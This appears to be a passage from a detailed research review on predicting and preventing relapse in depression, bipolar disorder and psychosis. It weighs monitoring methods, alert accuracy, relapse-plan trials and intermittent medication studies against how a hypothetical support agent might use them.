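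Smit and Snippe acknowledge that coming off antidepressants might itself make people restless, but they point out that everyone in the study was stopping medication, while restlessness rose mainly in those who relapsed. This reasonably answers the worry that the alerts detected only withdrawal. It doesn't establish that restlessness would be as informative in someone whose medication was stable, or whose agent was merely talking to them less often. The participants were mostly highly educated, and the analysis excluded people who answered too few questions or relapsed before they had given six weeks of ratings, though an agent would encounter many people in both of these groups.

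Two other papers use control charts in what appears to be the same group. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* applies them to several feelings and also has 41 participants who were stopping antidepressants. *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* examines whether tracking how much feelings vary, as well as their average level, helps. It also has 41 participants and 22 relapses. The three papers therefore shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, a later study using phone location data, describes earlier charts of people's emotions as having limited sensitivity and moderate accuracy.

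How much warning a chart gives can depend heavily on which feeling it tracks. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* reanalyses the ratings of one man who began tapering his antidepressant on day 42 of a long self-monitoring experiment and relapsed around day 127. His restlessness crossed the limit on day 51. His ratings of feeling "down" crossed it briefly around days 92 and 126 but stayed above it only from day 139, after the relapse had begun. An agent that asked him only whether he felt low would have missed most of the warning. However, day 51 was only nine days into the taper, when withdrawal would also be expected to cause restlessness.

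Everyday events also affect these ratings. In *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) note that an unpleasant event typically raises negative feelings by half to one standard deviation, while weekends lower them. They simulated daily ratings and adjusted the charts for both effects. Depending on the method and the size of the change, the adjusted charts detected a coming depression 1 to 16 days sooner, with no increase in false alarms. The gain was largest when events had strong effects. The evidence is only a simulation and one real case, but it suggests that an agent could use what it learns in conversation to interpret ratings. If it already knew about Ruth's row with her head teacher, it could allow for that when she rated herself as tense that evening.

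The agent would also have to know what the user is like when well. Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues point out that control charts need enough ratings from a healthy period, which are hard to collect from a single person. They investigated whether data from other healthy people could help. Someone who first opens a support app during a crisis has no ratings from a healthy period to provide.

### Slow recovery from small upsets

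Other researchers look for a pattern called critical slowing down. The idea comes from studying systems that can shift suddenly from one state to another, such as a climate or an animal population. As the tipping point approaches, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In a person, a bad mood after a missed bus might last until evening, when it used to lift by lunchtime. Each mood rating then predicts the next one more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The ratings may also vary more.

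Researchers call these patterns "early warning signals", which is easily confused with "early warning signs". A sign is something that Ruth or her sister could notice, such as a run of short nights, whereas a signal is a statistical pattern across hundreds of ratings that Ruth might be unaware of.

*Early warning signals based on momentary affect dynamics* (Wichers, Smit and Snippe, 2020) reports warning signals in one person about a month before a relapse of depression. They appeared before the person felt more down or reported being at risk. This repeated an earlier finding, also in a single person. Two cases make the idea worth testing, but they can't show how often the signals appear in people who stay well.

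### Bipolar disorder

Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, tested early warning signs in 20 people who had had at least two episodes in the past year. The participants answered questions five times a day for about four months. Eleven had one or two sudden shifts, defined as a rise of six or more points within a week on a mania or depression questionnaire.

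Rising autocorrelation helped a little, raising the probability of a manic shift from 32% to 48% and of a depressive shift from 36% to 46%. Wider swings were less useful. They raised the probability of a manic shift to 41%, but for depression they did worse than the base rate. The absence of signals was hardly informative for either kind of shift. A few feelings looked far better than the rest. For example, rising autocorrelation in feeling "full of ideas" appeared only in people who had a shift. But Bos and colleagues tested 17 feelings in several ways on a handful of people, so some would probably look perfect by chance. In people who had two shifts, the signals before one often failed to appear before the other. Bos and colleagues also worked backwards from the date of each shift, whereas an agent would have to decide each day whether a shift was coming. They conclude that the method is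 far from ready for clinical use.

Vazquez-Montes, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes*, tested a method closer to what an agent could do, because it needed only weekly questionnaires about mania and depression. They applied control charts to the scores of 146 people. Alerts came before 30% of manic episodes and 33% of depressive ones, but only 7% of the alerts for mania and 9% of those for depression were followed by an episode.

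These numbers are discouraging for an agent that relies on a weekly mood score. They are less damaging to Ruth's plan, because the questionnaires asked everyone the same general questions and didn't cover her own signs, such as colours looking brighter or messaging old colleagues after midnight. A personal list could predict the next episode much better than a general questionnaire, but neither study measured this, and it needs to be tested before anyone assumes it.

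### How many alerts would be right?

Ruth can't do much with a sensitivity of 71%. The positive predictive value of an alert is more useful to her, and it comes from this formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the share of all cases that are correct alerts. The bottom line adds the false alarms.

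The pooled estimates from Gleeson and colleagues are 71% sensitivity and 64% specificity. If 1,000 people are each followed for one month (1,000 person-months) and 1.7% relapse, about 12 of the 17 people who relapse would have an alert. So would about 354 (36%) of the 983 who don't relapse. About 12 of the 366 alerts would therefore be correct. The table repeats the calculation for a group in which 10% relapse each month.

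| In 1,000 person-months | 1.7% relapse each month | 10% relapse each month |
|---|---|---|
| Relapses | 17 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 12 | 71 |
| Missed relapses | 5 | 29 |
| False alarms | 354 | 324 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 3% | about 18% |

Both monthly rates are assumptions. The lower one is realistic for some groups. Gleeson and colleagues report that just over half of people relapse within three to four years of a first psychotic episode, or roughly 1.5% to 2% a month if the risk is spread evenly. A rate of 10% a month describes a group at high risk, in which about 72% of people would relapse within a year.

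An alert is informative in both groups. In the first, it nearly doubles the chance of relapse in that month, from 1.7% to 3.3%, but the risk is still small. With the same sensitivity and a 1.7% base rate, specificity would have to be nearly 99% for half of the alerts to be right.

By the same arithmetic, the depression result would be weaker in a group where fewer people relapsed. Three quarters of the alerts from Smit and Snippe's chart were right, in a group where 54% relapsed. If only 10% had relapsed over the same period and the chart had worked equally well, about 22% of its alerts would have been right.

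The monthly example is only an illustration, because the studies behind the pooled figures did not measure accuracy month by month. They followed people for different lengths of time, and someone who stayed well might count as one false alarm however long the study lasted. If the 64% specificity described people over six months, and false alarms were equally likely in each month, the specificity for a single month would be about 93%. With the same monthly sensitivity and the lower relapse rate, there would then be about 70 false alarms instead of 354, and about 15% of alerts would be right. The 7% and 9% that Vazquez-Montes and colleagues found in real weekly scores fall between this 15% and the figure in the monthly example, though for a different illness and questionnaire.

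A person's base rate of relapse also changes over time. If Ruth has been well for two years and takes her medication, two nights of short sleep in the week of the school play probably mean very little. If she stopped her medication last month, her risk is higher before any sign appears, and the same nights deserve much more attention. An agent that knew only about her sleep would treat both cases the same.

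## Does acting on early warning signs prevent relapse?

Acting on early warning signs probably does help prevent relapse in mania and psychosis, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears from the main results. In most trials, everyone kept their usual care, including any medication, and one group also learned to recognise their early warning signs and act on them. Trials that withdrew medication until signs appeared tested a different approach. In several trials of psychosis, about half as many people relapsed in the group taught to act on warning signs as in the comparison group. However, most of these trials were small, and the people taught to act on signs nearly always got extra attention too, so it is hard to tell what helped.

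Acting on alerts can be worthwhile even if most of them are false. If an alert leads only to a phone call, a service can accept many unnecessary calls as long as the others prevent enough relapses.

### Mania

*Randomised controlled trial of efficacy of teaching patients with bipolar disorder* (Perry, Tarrier and colleagues, 1999) studied 69 people who had relapsed in the previous year. The researchers randomly assigned about half to routine care alone and the rest to routine care plus 7 to 12 sessions with a research psychologist. In the sessions, each person identified the early signs of their own manias and depressions, made a plan for getting treatment quickly and rehearsed it. The researchers interviewed both groups every six months for 18 months.

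A quarter of people in the routine care group had had a manic relapse by week 17, whereas the group with plans didn't reach that proportion until week 65. Perry and colleagues also found that the plan group had fewer manic relapses over the 18 months (a median difference of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 52%) and better social functioning and employment. The plans had no effect on how soon or how often people became depressed.

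This difference between mania and depression fits what patients report about the signs. Ruth's two short nights without tiredness stand out from her ordinary life more than another tired week would. The difference also makes the psychologist's company a less likely explanation for the result, since regular friendly attention would presumably help with depression at least as much as with mania. But Smith, Jones and Simpson (2010), in *Psychoeducation for bipolar disorder*, point out that most of the ill health in bipolar disorder comes from chronic depression. A plan that prevents only mania would therefore leave most of that ill health unaddressed.

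These patients had learned to contact a service that could treat them. An agent could help someone write and rehearse such a plan and urge them to ring the nurse. The trial provides no evidence that talking to an agent would itself stop a manic episode.

Lobban, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Enhanced relapse prevention for bipolar disorder by community mental health teams*, tested whether care coordinators could deliver relapse prevention instead of psychologists. They gave 12 hours of training to the coordinators, who mostly monitor medication, give emotional support and help with practical problems such as housing. The coordinators then offered their patients six one-hour sessions. Lobban and colleagues randomised 23 teams instead of individual patients, because a trained coordinator would probably use some of the method with all their patients.

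Over 48 weeks, 26 of the 56 people in the trained teams relapsed (46%), compared with 24 of the 40 in the other teams (60%). Allowing for people who left the study early, Lobban and colleagues estimated that half of the people in the trained teams would relapse within 42 weeks, compared with 33.5 weeks in the other teams. The estimated risk of relapse at any given time was 21% lower in the trained teams, but the confidence interval ran from 55% lower to 38% higher, so the trial is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Social and occupational functioning improved significantly more over time in the trained teams.

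Two problems could have made the plan look better than it was. The researchers were not supposed to know which teams had been trained, but they found out, usually when they rang care coordinators to check that a home visit would be safe. About half of the participants joined after their team had learned which group it was in, so staff in the trained teams might have put forward people they expected to do well. Only 17 people had mania or hypomania as their first relapse, too few to test whether Perry's result for mania holds in ordinary clinics.

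*Enhanced relapse prevention for bipolar disorder* (Lobban, Gamble and colleagues, 2007), the protocol for this trial, cites a Cochrane review that gives the method some further support. The review found that adding this kind of training to medication delayed relapse and reduced hospital admissions.

A care coordinator is more like a support agent than a research psychologist is, because most of a coordinator's contact with people is ordinary support. ERPonline, a web-based version of the same method, is an even closer match. *Assessing Feasibility and Acceptability of Web-Based Enhanced Relapse Prevention for Bipolar Disorder* describes a trial in which 47 people got access at once and 49 went on a waiting list. Participants found the site acceptable, and 76% were still taking part in follow-up at 48 weeks. However, the study tested whether such a trial was practical, and 96 people are too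 few to establish whether a website can prevent relapse.

### Psychosis

Herz and colleagues (2000) studied 82 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. Half joined a programme of weekly patient groups and fortnightly family groups, and the other half received usual care. Each person in the programme also had someone, such as a clinician or relative, who helped them check for early warning signs every week. Over 18 months, 17% of the people in the programme relapsed, compared with 34% of those in usual care. Fewer people in the programme went into hospital.

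According to Eisner and colleagues, a researcher assessed patients for relapse when their clinicians reported early warning signs. Clinicians in usual care did not check for these signs every week, so they may have missed some relapses. If so, the programme's real advantage was larger than it appeared. But the programme included so much contact with staff, other patients and families that the weekly checks may have been a small part of the benefit.

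Van Meijel and colleagues (2006) tested a simpler approach in a trial of 95 people. Nurses and families helped those in the plan group watch for their own warning signs. About twice as many people relapsed in usual care as in the plan group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected 40% of the usual care group to relapse within the year, but fewer did, so the trial was probably too small to detect a difference. In the plan group, 22% dropped out, compared with 5% in usual care. If those who dropped out were getting worse, the plan would look more effective than it was.

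The Cochrane review *Training to recognise the early signs of recurrence in schizophrenia* combined many such trials. In 15 trials with 1,502 people, 23% relapsed with early-signs training and 43% with usual care. The confidence interval for the relative reduction in relapse was 21% to 64%. Hospital admission was also less common with training, at 19% compared with 39%.

These differences are large, but Cochrane rated the evidence as very low quality, its lowest grade, and expects further research to change the estimates. Many of the trials did not randomise people properly or did not blind the assessors to who was in which group. Time to relapse also did not differ significantly between the groups. Training that prevents relapses would seem likely to delay them on average too, but only six trials with 550 people reported the timing, so they may have missed a real difference.

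For an agent, the more serious limitation is that only one of the review's 34 trials tested early-signs training without another psychological treatment. The review therefore provides evidence for packages that include a list of signs, but very little about what would happen if software gave someone only the list.

### Extra therapy when signs appear

In most of these trials, people with plans had regular sessions whether or not signs appeared. Gumley and colleagues (2003) tested an approach much closer to resuming support in response to a signal. Their trial included 144 relapse-prone people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, half of whom stayed in usual care.

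Each person in the other half met a clinical psychologist to work out their relapse signature and the beliefs that might speed up a relapse, such as "other people are always criticising me" or "I can't do anything to stop this". They then filled in a questionnaire about their own signs every fortnight and posted it back. If the signs increased, they had cognitive behavioural therapy two or three times a week until the signs returned to their usual level.

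Over a year, 18% of the therapy group relapsed (about 13 people), compared with 35% of the usual care group (about 25). That is one fewer relapse for every six people offered the therapy. Hospital admissions were also lower, at 15% compared with 26%, but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups at the start.

The people who assessed relapse knew who had received the therapy, which Eisner and colleagues consider a major weakness. An assessor who believed in the therapy might have been more willing to attribute two bad weeks to stress rather than relapse. Because assessments were scheduled at 12, 26 and 52 weeks, short relapses between them could also have been missed unless a clinician suspected one. Hospital admissions depend less on an assessor's opinion, and the evidence that the therapy reduced them was weaker.

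Therapists probably also responded to many false alarms. Tait and colleagues (2002) tested the postal questionnaire with 20 people. Alerts preceded three of the four relapses, but nine of the 16 people who did not relapse also had an alert. Some of those nine alerts may have been correct, because some participants received extra medication after an alert, which could have prevented a relapse. Even so, a clinic that used this questionnaire would need enough psychologists to hold several sessions a week with many people who were not about to relapse. An agent could provide extra conversations far more cheaply, but they would still take up the user's time.

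Tait's system also counted a missing questionnaire as a possible warning sign. An agent could do the same when a user who normally writes every evening stops, as long as it checks whether they are on holiday.

The trial had no group that received the same amount of therapy spread evenly through the year, which is its biggest gap for anyone choosing between resuming and sustaining support. Such a group might have done just as well. The best available hint that timing matters comes from other trials. Eisner and colleagues report that cognitive behavioural therapy not tied to early warning signs does not seem to reduce relapse in psychosis, although one trial found a benefit among patients who completed the full therapy. But patients and therapists differ from trial to trial, so comparing results across trials is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

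The therapists in this trial were also highly trained. An agent could easily talk to someone three times a week, but the trial doesn't show whether its conversations would have the same effect as a psychologist's sessions.

### EMPOWER

EMPOWER, a phone-based programme in Glasgow and Melbourne, comes closest to what an agent might do from day to day. Gumley, Bradstreet and colleagues (2022), in *The EMPOWER blended digital intervention for relapse prevention in schizophrenia*, report a 12-month trial that randomised eight community mental health services, with 73 participants who had relapsed within the previous two years. Of these, 42 were offered EMPOWER on top of usual care.

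The team's longer report, *Digital smartphone intervention to recognise and manage early warning signs in schizophrenia* (2022), describes the system. Once a day, people received 22 questions on their phone about mood, worry, closeness to other people, unusual experiences and similar topics. They could include up to three of their own early warning signs. High scores on some items brought up follow-up questions, for up to 56 questions in total. People could also view charts of their past answers and keep a diary. The team called day-to-day changes "ebb and flow" because they wanted people to see most of them as normal, not as a sign of danger.

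Each person's answers from the first four weeks set their baseline, though they could start again later if a relapse or another stressful event interrupted those weeks. An algorithm then compared each new set of answers with the baseline. After each set, the app sent a short message about self-care. If one area, such as mood, had changed slightly, the message was about that area. A larger change also produced a check-in prompt, which emailed the research team.

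A nurse or psychologist on the team then reviewed the answers and aimed to respond by the next working day. In Glasgow, a team member contacted the person to find out what was happening. In Melbourne, the team sent a summary to the person's clinicians. If the problem seemed to be more than a bad week, the care coordinator could arrange extra support. The evidence on accuracy suggests that many prompts will have an ordinary explanation, so it is important that a nurse can ask about it before anyone changes a prescription.

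People also had regular contact with a peer support worker, someone who had experienced mental health problems. The worker helped set up the app and rang every week during the baseline period, then about once a fortnight. They talked about what the charts might mean, and the worker could suggest a break from the daily questions if those had become a burden.

*Understanding Implementation of a Digital Self-Monitoring Intervention for Relapse Prevention in Psychosis* calls EMPOWER a just-in-time adaptive intervention, meaning that help changes with the person's needs. An agent that resumed support after warning signs would be another example. But people in EMPOWER kept their fortnightly calls even when they were well, so the trial tested steady support with more help available after an alert, rather than support that fades while people are well.

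Of the 41 people who had the app set up, 33 completed the baseline and then used the app for an average of 31.5 weeks, on four or five days a week. Eight of the 33 people in the EMPOWER group whose outcomes were known relapsed (24%), compared with 13 of 28 in usual care (46%). The confidence interval for the reduction ran from 2% to 74%, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

The people who judged relapse in the trial did not know who had used EMPOWER. Research assistants searched the clinical notes for signs of relapse and removed any mention of the programme, and two experienced clinicians then judged the anonymised summaries. This deals with the main weakness of the 2003 trial, but relying on clinical notes may introduce another bias. At the start, 55% of the usual care group had named a carer, compared with 24% of the EMPOWER group. Clinics usually record calls from relatives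 in the notes, so relapses may have been easier to find in the usual care group.

Missing outcomes are a bigger concern. Relapse data were missing for nine of the 42 people in the EMPOWER group and three of the 31 in usual care. If all nine had relapsed and none of the three had, the relapse rates would have been nearly equal, at 40% with EMPOWER and 42% with usual care. That is an extreme case, but Gumley and colleagues think the extra dropouts were related to the burden and unwanted effects of monitoring, so the people who left may well have differed from those who stayed.

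Fear of relapse was lower in the EMPOWER group after a year, by 7.5 points on the Fear of Recurrence Scale according to the team's journal article and by 4.3 according to their longer report. The article's confidence interval runs from −14.45 to 0.60, so it includes the possibility of no difference. But the upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, since −0.60 would put the estimate in the middle of the interval, as expected. Either way, people who found the daily questions frightening may have been among those who left the study, and the average would then exclude their scores.

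The article covers the check-in prompts only in an appendix, and the published relapse results do not separate people who had a prompt from those who didn't. A developer would want to know how many prompts came before a relapse, how many led to a conversation, and how often that conversation changed the person's care. Without that information, a developer cannot tell whether the lower relapse rate came from the prompts, the daily messages, the peer support or chance.

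The results suggest that the programme did not work mainly by giving clinicians better information. People shared their data with staff only occasionally, and many care coordinators left during the trial. Gumley and colleagues had expected people and clinicians to make more decisions together, but they did not. Changing what clinicians did had also proved hard in earlier studies of phone monitoring. An agent that detected a warning sign and emailed a busy clinic might therefore achieve little unless someone had agreed to read the email and act on it.

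EMPOWER was a feasibility trial, designed to find out whether people would join, use the app and stay in the study. Gumley and colleagues say the results are not evidence that the intervention works. They propose a main trial of 500 people, large enough to detect a 30% reduction in relapse. The difference in the feasibility trial was much larger, but small trials often overestimate effects, so it is reasonable to expect a smaller difference in the main trial.

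### Depression

In recurrent depression, a relapse plan is usually one part of a longer course of psychological therapy. In mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, for example, the plan comes only towards the end. If fewer people relapse after the whole course, researchers can't tell how much the plan contributed. To isolate its effect, they would have to give everyone the course but include the plan for only half of them.

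Trials in bipolar disorder offer some indirect evidence, because several counted depression separately. Perry's plans had no effect on depression. In the trial by Lobban and colleagues, two-thirds of first relapses were depressive. The estimated risk of a depressive first relapse was 22% lower with the plan, but the confidence interval ran from 61% lower to 53% higher.

Longer programmes have mixed results. Smith and colleagues describe a US trial by Simon and colleagues (2006) in which more than 400 people received either usual care or a programme that included group sessions and monthly phone calls from a nurse. Over two years, the programme reduced symptoms of mania but not depression. Miklowitz and colleagues (2000) tested a 21-session programme in a trial of 101 people. Whole families learned about the illness and practised communicating and solving problems. Patients then had fewer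 depressive symptoms, but their manic symptoms were no better.

In the trials where depression did improve, the treatment covered much more than spotting signs. This is only a rough pattern in a handful of trials, and bipolar depression may respond differently from recurrent depression. But it is a good reason not to assume a plan that helps someone get early treatment for mania will do the same for depression. If Ruth stopped going to choir, an agent that only reminded her to ring the nurse would be relying on the part of her plan with the least evidence.

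### Signs, contact or medication?

Three explanations could account for most of the benefits in these trials. People may have caught relapses early by watching for signs. They may have done better because they received regular attention. Or they may have taken their medication more reliably, either because the sessions recommended it or because they trusted the staff more.

Colom and colleagues in Barcelona went furthest towards ruling out the second explanation. In a 2003 trial that Smith and colleagues review, 120 people with bipolar disorder who had been well for at least six months joined groups run by the same two psychologists. Half attended 21 sessions about the illness, early warning signs, taking medication and keeping regular habits, and the other half attended 20 meetings without this teaching. Over the next two years, fewer of the people who received the teaching relapsed, and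 both manic and depressive relapses came later. Company and attention can't easily explain this, because both halves had nearly the same amount of each.

Better use of medication is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among the people in that trial who took lithium, a drug that helps prevent episodes, those in the teaching group had higher and steadier blood levels of the drug. They may have relapsed less because they missed fewer doses. But Colom and colleagues ran another trial with 50 people who were already taking all their medication as prescribed, and the teaching group still had fewer relapses. Better adherence therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, at least in bipolar disorder, although the trial was too small to be sure. Early warning signs were also only one of the four topics taught, so the benefit might have come from the advice about regular habits.

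In a study of 57 people with psychosis, Lee and colleagues (2010) found that fewer people relapsed after early-signs training, but the difference was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06) after adjusting for how reliably people took their medication. The training included information about the benefits of medication. The study was also not randomised, so the groups may have differed from the start.

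A trial with an agent could separate these explanations more clearly than a clinic can. Every participant would make a relapse plan and have the same number of conversations with the agent over a year. The agent would save some of its conversations with a randomly chosen half for times when warning signs appeared, and talk to the other half on a fixed schedule. It would give both groups the same advice about medication, and researchers would check how much of it people took. If the groups did equally well, the timing of support would matter less than its amount, and there would be little reason to prefer resuming support to sustaining it.

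## Is restarting support at the first signs as safe as sustaining it?

Restarting antipsychotic medication at the first signs of relapse is less safe than sustaining it. In trials since the 1980s, psychiatrists have stopped people's medication, watched for early warning signs and restarted the drug when signs appeared. About twice as many people relapsed as among those who stayed on medication. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with conversation, so these trials are the nearest evidence on whether an agent could safely fade its support and resume it later. The evidence is indirect, because stopping a drug has physical effects that ending a conversation doesn't.

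### Stopping medication until the signs return

Antipsychotic drugs lower the risk of relapse in schizophrenia, but many people find the side effects hard to live with. The newer drugs can cause weight gain, changes in blood sugar and sexual problems. Years of treatment can also lead to tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that becomes more likely as the lifetime dose rises. Perhaps one or two people in ten would never have a second episode even without the drugs, but doctors can't tell in advance who they are.

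Psychiatrists hoped that targeted intermittent treatment would spare people much of this. The doctor lowers the dose in steps to zero, and staff then check regularly for early warning signs. If signs appear, the person restarts the drug, and the doctor tapers it again once the person has settled.

*Intermittent Versus Maintenance Neuroleptic Long-Term Treatment in Schizophrenia* (Pietzcker and colleagues, 1993) reports the most informative of these trials. The researchers randomly assigned 364 outpatients in Germany to stay on medication, to stop and restart at early warning signs, or to stop and restart only once a relapse had begun. Over two years, 23% of those who stayed on medication relapsed, as did 49% of those who restarted at the signs and 63% of those who waited for a relapse.

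Compared with waiting for a relapse, continued medication prevented about 40 relapses per 100 people, while restarting medication at the early warning signs prevented about 14. Restarting at the signs therefore helped, but it prevented only about a third as many relapses as continued medication.

As in Gumley's 2003 trial, the people who judged relapse knew which treatment each person was getting, and this may have exaggerated the difference. Many people also dropped out of their assigned treatment. Eisner and colleagues put the dropout at 43% for those assigned to continue medication, 60% for those assigned to restart it at early signs and 67% for those assigned to wait. The figures of 23% and 49% are therefore uncertain, though the gap between them is wide.

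Pietzcker and colleagues found no significant difference in side effects or well-being, even though people who stopped took much less medication overall. Only one of the 11 randomised trials of intermittent treatment that Eisner and colleagues reviewed found fewer side effects. They suggest this may be because some people in the continued-medication groups weren't taking everything their doctors prescribed, or because repeatedly stopping and starting a drug causes side effects of its own. Less medication might still lower the risk of tardive dyskinesia over many years, but a two-year trial would probably miss this effect.

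Seven of the 11 trials reported how many people relapsed in each group, and in six of them significantly more people relapsed with intermittent treatment. The exception was *Intermittent vs maintenance medication in schizophrenia* (Herz, Glazer and colleagues, 1991), which followed 101 people for two years. In that trial, 30% relapsed with intermittent treatment and 16% with continued medication. However, the researchers removed anyone who had three separate spells of warning signs in a year or one spell longer than nine weeks, which excluded 46% of the intermittent group and 14% of the other group. Many of the people most likely to relapse were therefore removed before they could be counted, so the true difference was probably larger.

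Results for hospital admission were less consistent. Four trials found an advantage for continued medication and five found no significant difference. People on intermittent treatment may have had milder relapses, or staff may have hesitated to admit someone whose medication they had stopped. Several trials were also very small.

A short trial can make intermittent treatment look safe. In *Trial of brief intermittent neuroleptic prophylaxis for selected schizophrenic outpatients*, Jolley, Hirsch and colleagues (1989) reported on 54 people after one year. Three of those who had stopped their regular medication had gone into hospital, compared with two of those who had continued. Eisner and colleagues report that after two years the numbers were eight and two, and that half of the intermittent group had relapsed, compared with 12% of the continuous group. A developer who tested fading support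 for six months could easily judge it safe too soon.

### After a first episode

People who have had only one episode might seem better candidates for stopping medication, since some will never have another. Researchers who reanalysed Pietzcker's trial found similar two-year relapse rates among first-episode patients, 42% with intermittent treatment and 38% with continued medication. But they chose this subgroup after the trial, and Eisner and colleagues point out that only one of the two analyses supported the conclusion. Two later trials properly tested intermittent treatment in first-episode patients.

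In *Guided Discontinuation Versus Maintenance Treatment in Remitted First-Episode Psychosis*, Wunderink, Nienhuis and colleagues (2007) studied 128 people in the Netherlands whose psychotic symptoms had been in remission for six months. Doctors tapered the medication of about half of them, and slowed or reversed the taper if symptoms returned. Over the next 18 months, 43% of this group relapsed, compared with 21% of those who stayed on medication.

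Only 14 of the 65 people in the tapering group stopped completely and stayed well without restarting. Another 21 stopped but had to restart, most of them because of a relapse. The remaining 30 never stopped, perhaps often because symptoms returned as the dose was reduced. The 43% therefore describes people who tried to stop medication, many of whom were still taking some.

The relapses were mostly mild and rarely lasted more than a month. Few people went into hospital, and the two groups had similar quality of life and social functioning. In the tapering group, 35% had a paid job of at least 16 hours a week at the end, compared with 17% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. Wunderink and colleagues credit close monitoring and easy access to care for keeping the relapses short. They also note that a person who tries stopping and fails at least learns that the medication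 was helping.

In *Relapse Prevention in First-Episode Schizophrenia*, Gaebel, Riesbeck and colleagues (2011) used a much stricter system for acting on signs. All participants had already taken medication for a year without relapsing. A doctor then saw them every two weeks, rated 45 possible warning signs from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe), and also assessed psychotic symptoms, daily functioning and recent stressful events.

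The response had two levels, similar to Ruth's warning and danger levels. People got an extra appointment if they scored a total of 10 points on the 22 general signs, such as restlessness or trouble sleeping, or if they had a single very stressful event. People who scored 10 points got medication if the doctor also judged their risk of relapse to be at least moderate. Those who had stopped their antipsychotic took either that drug again or lorazepam, a sedative, for up to four weeks. Those who had never stopped added one of these drugs to what they were taking.

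Over a year, four of the 21 people on intermittent treatment relapsed (19%), and none of the 23 on continued medication did. Gaebel and colleagues used a strict definition of relapse. On a broader measure, 57% of the intermittent group and 4% of the continued group got worse. Other papers sometimes quote these larger figures, but they are not relapse rates. Quality of life was similar in the two groups. The trial was small. The people on intermittent treatment started with somewhat worse negative symptoms, such as low motivation and flattened emotion, but adjusting for this made no real difference to the results.

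These 44 people were also unusually good candidates. They came from a pool of 96 who had finished a year of treatment. About half never began the comparison, mainly because they were unstable, missed appointments or had strong views about taking medication. An agent would have many users like those left out.

### Why did restarting fall short?

The simplest explanation is that staff didn't check often enough. Eisner and colleagues collected the relapse rates and monitoring schedules of the seven trials. The trials not yet described include one by Ruskin and colleagues (1994) in people over 50 and one by Wiedemann and colleagues (2001) in which both groups received family therapy.

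| Trial | Length | How often staff checked for signs | Relapse with continued medication | Relapse with intermittent treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolley | 2 years | Monthly | 12% | 50% |
| Herz and colleagues | 2 years | Weekly | 16% | 30% |
| Pietzcker and colleagues | 2 years | Monthly | 23% | 49% |
| Ruskin | 1 year | Fortnightly | 12% | 50% |
| Wiedemann | 18 months | Weekly to monthly | 4% | 35% |
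| Wunderink and colleagues | 18 months | Up to the doctor | 21% | 43% |
| Gaebel and colleagues | 1 year | Fortnightly | 0% | 19% |

The gap is smallest in the trial with weekly checks, but that trial also removed many people before they could relapse. Ruskin's trial used fortnightly checks and had one of the largest gaps, although only 31 people took part. The table doesn't show that more frequent checks would have solved the problem.

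Pietzcker's results allow a rough estimate of how many more relapses better checks might have prevented. The estimate assumes that monthly checks caught half of the warning signs too late, which is the upper end of Eisner and colleagues' estimate, and that catching those signs in time would have helped as much as catching the others did. Better checks could then have doubled the relapses prevented from 14 to 28 in every 100 people, and about 35% would have relapsed. That is well below 49% but still above the 23% on continued medication.

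Some relapses may also come too quickly for any practical schedule. In *Symptom Recurrence Following Intermittent Treatment in First-Episode Schizophrenia* (2012), Emsley, Oosthuizen and colleagues followed 33 people in Cape Town who stopped medication after two years of successful treatment. Symptoms had returned in 79% of them after one year and 97% after three.

These patients still seemed well at the last visit before symptoms returned, but on average that visit was about three weeks before the first changes their families remembered. This is a good argument against relying on visits every two months, but not against more frequent checks. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have relapsed on medication.

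Catching a sign in time helps only if the response works. In Gaebel's trial, none of the eight people who restarted an antipsychotic improved enough to remain in the study. They left after an average of 17 days because they were still getting worse. We can't tell whether restarting slowed the decline, because the group was so small and there was no untreated group with similar signs for comparison. But Gaebel and colleagues accept that some relapses may be unavoidable once the signs appear, even with prompt treatment at a proper dose. They also suggest that doctors may have reacted too slowly, and that the signs would at best have picked up about 80% of coming relapses.

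Marder and colleagues (1994), in *Fluphenazine vs placebo supplementation for prodromal signs of relapse in schizophrenia*, tested the response separately by giving people with warning signs either fluphenazine or a placebo. All 80 patients were already receiving low-dose fluphenazine injections, so the trial tested whether extra fluphenazine tablets helped the 36 who developed signs. Over two years, the tablets did not significantly change the risk of worsening. They seemed to help in the second year, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and Eisner and colleagues give it little weight until someone replicates it.

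Marder's team also concluded that the signs were fairly good at identifying which patients would eventually get worse but not very good at detecting when this was about to happen. If that is right, two weeks of extra support after each alert is poorly matched to the risk the alert indicates. An agent might do better to respond to repeated signs by continuing its support for several months.

### Could stopping still be better in the long run?

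Counting relapses in the first year or two may miss some benefits of less treatment. Wunderink and colleagues (2013) followed up 103 of the 128 people from their trial about seven years after it began. Of those originally assigned to tapering, 40% had recovered in both symptoms and daily life, compared with 18% of those assigned to continued medication. Almost all of the difference was in daily functioning. Relapse rates had become similar by then, and about 62% of the tapering group and 69% of the other group had relapsed at least once.

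This is the best evidence for accepting some early relapses in exchange for greater independence, but a trial in Hong Kong had different long-term results. It included 178 people who had stayed well on medication for at least a year after a first episode. As Emsley and colleagues report, 79% of those who switched to a placebo relapsed within a year, compared with 41% of those who continued the drug. When Hui and colleagues (2018) followed them up ten years later, 39% of the placebo group had a poor outcome, such as persistent psychotic symptoms, compared with 21% of those who had continued the drug. Wunderink's doctors tapered the medication and could change course, whereas the Hong Kong trial replaced it with a placebo. This might explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has tested that directly.

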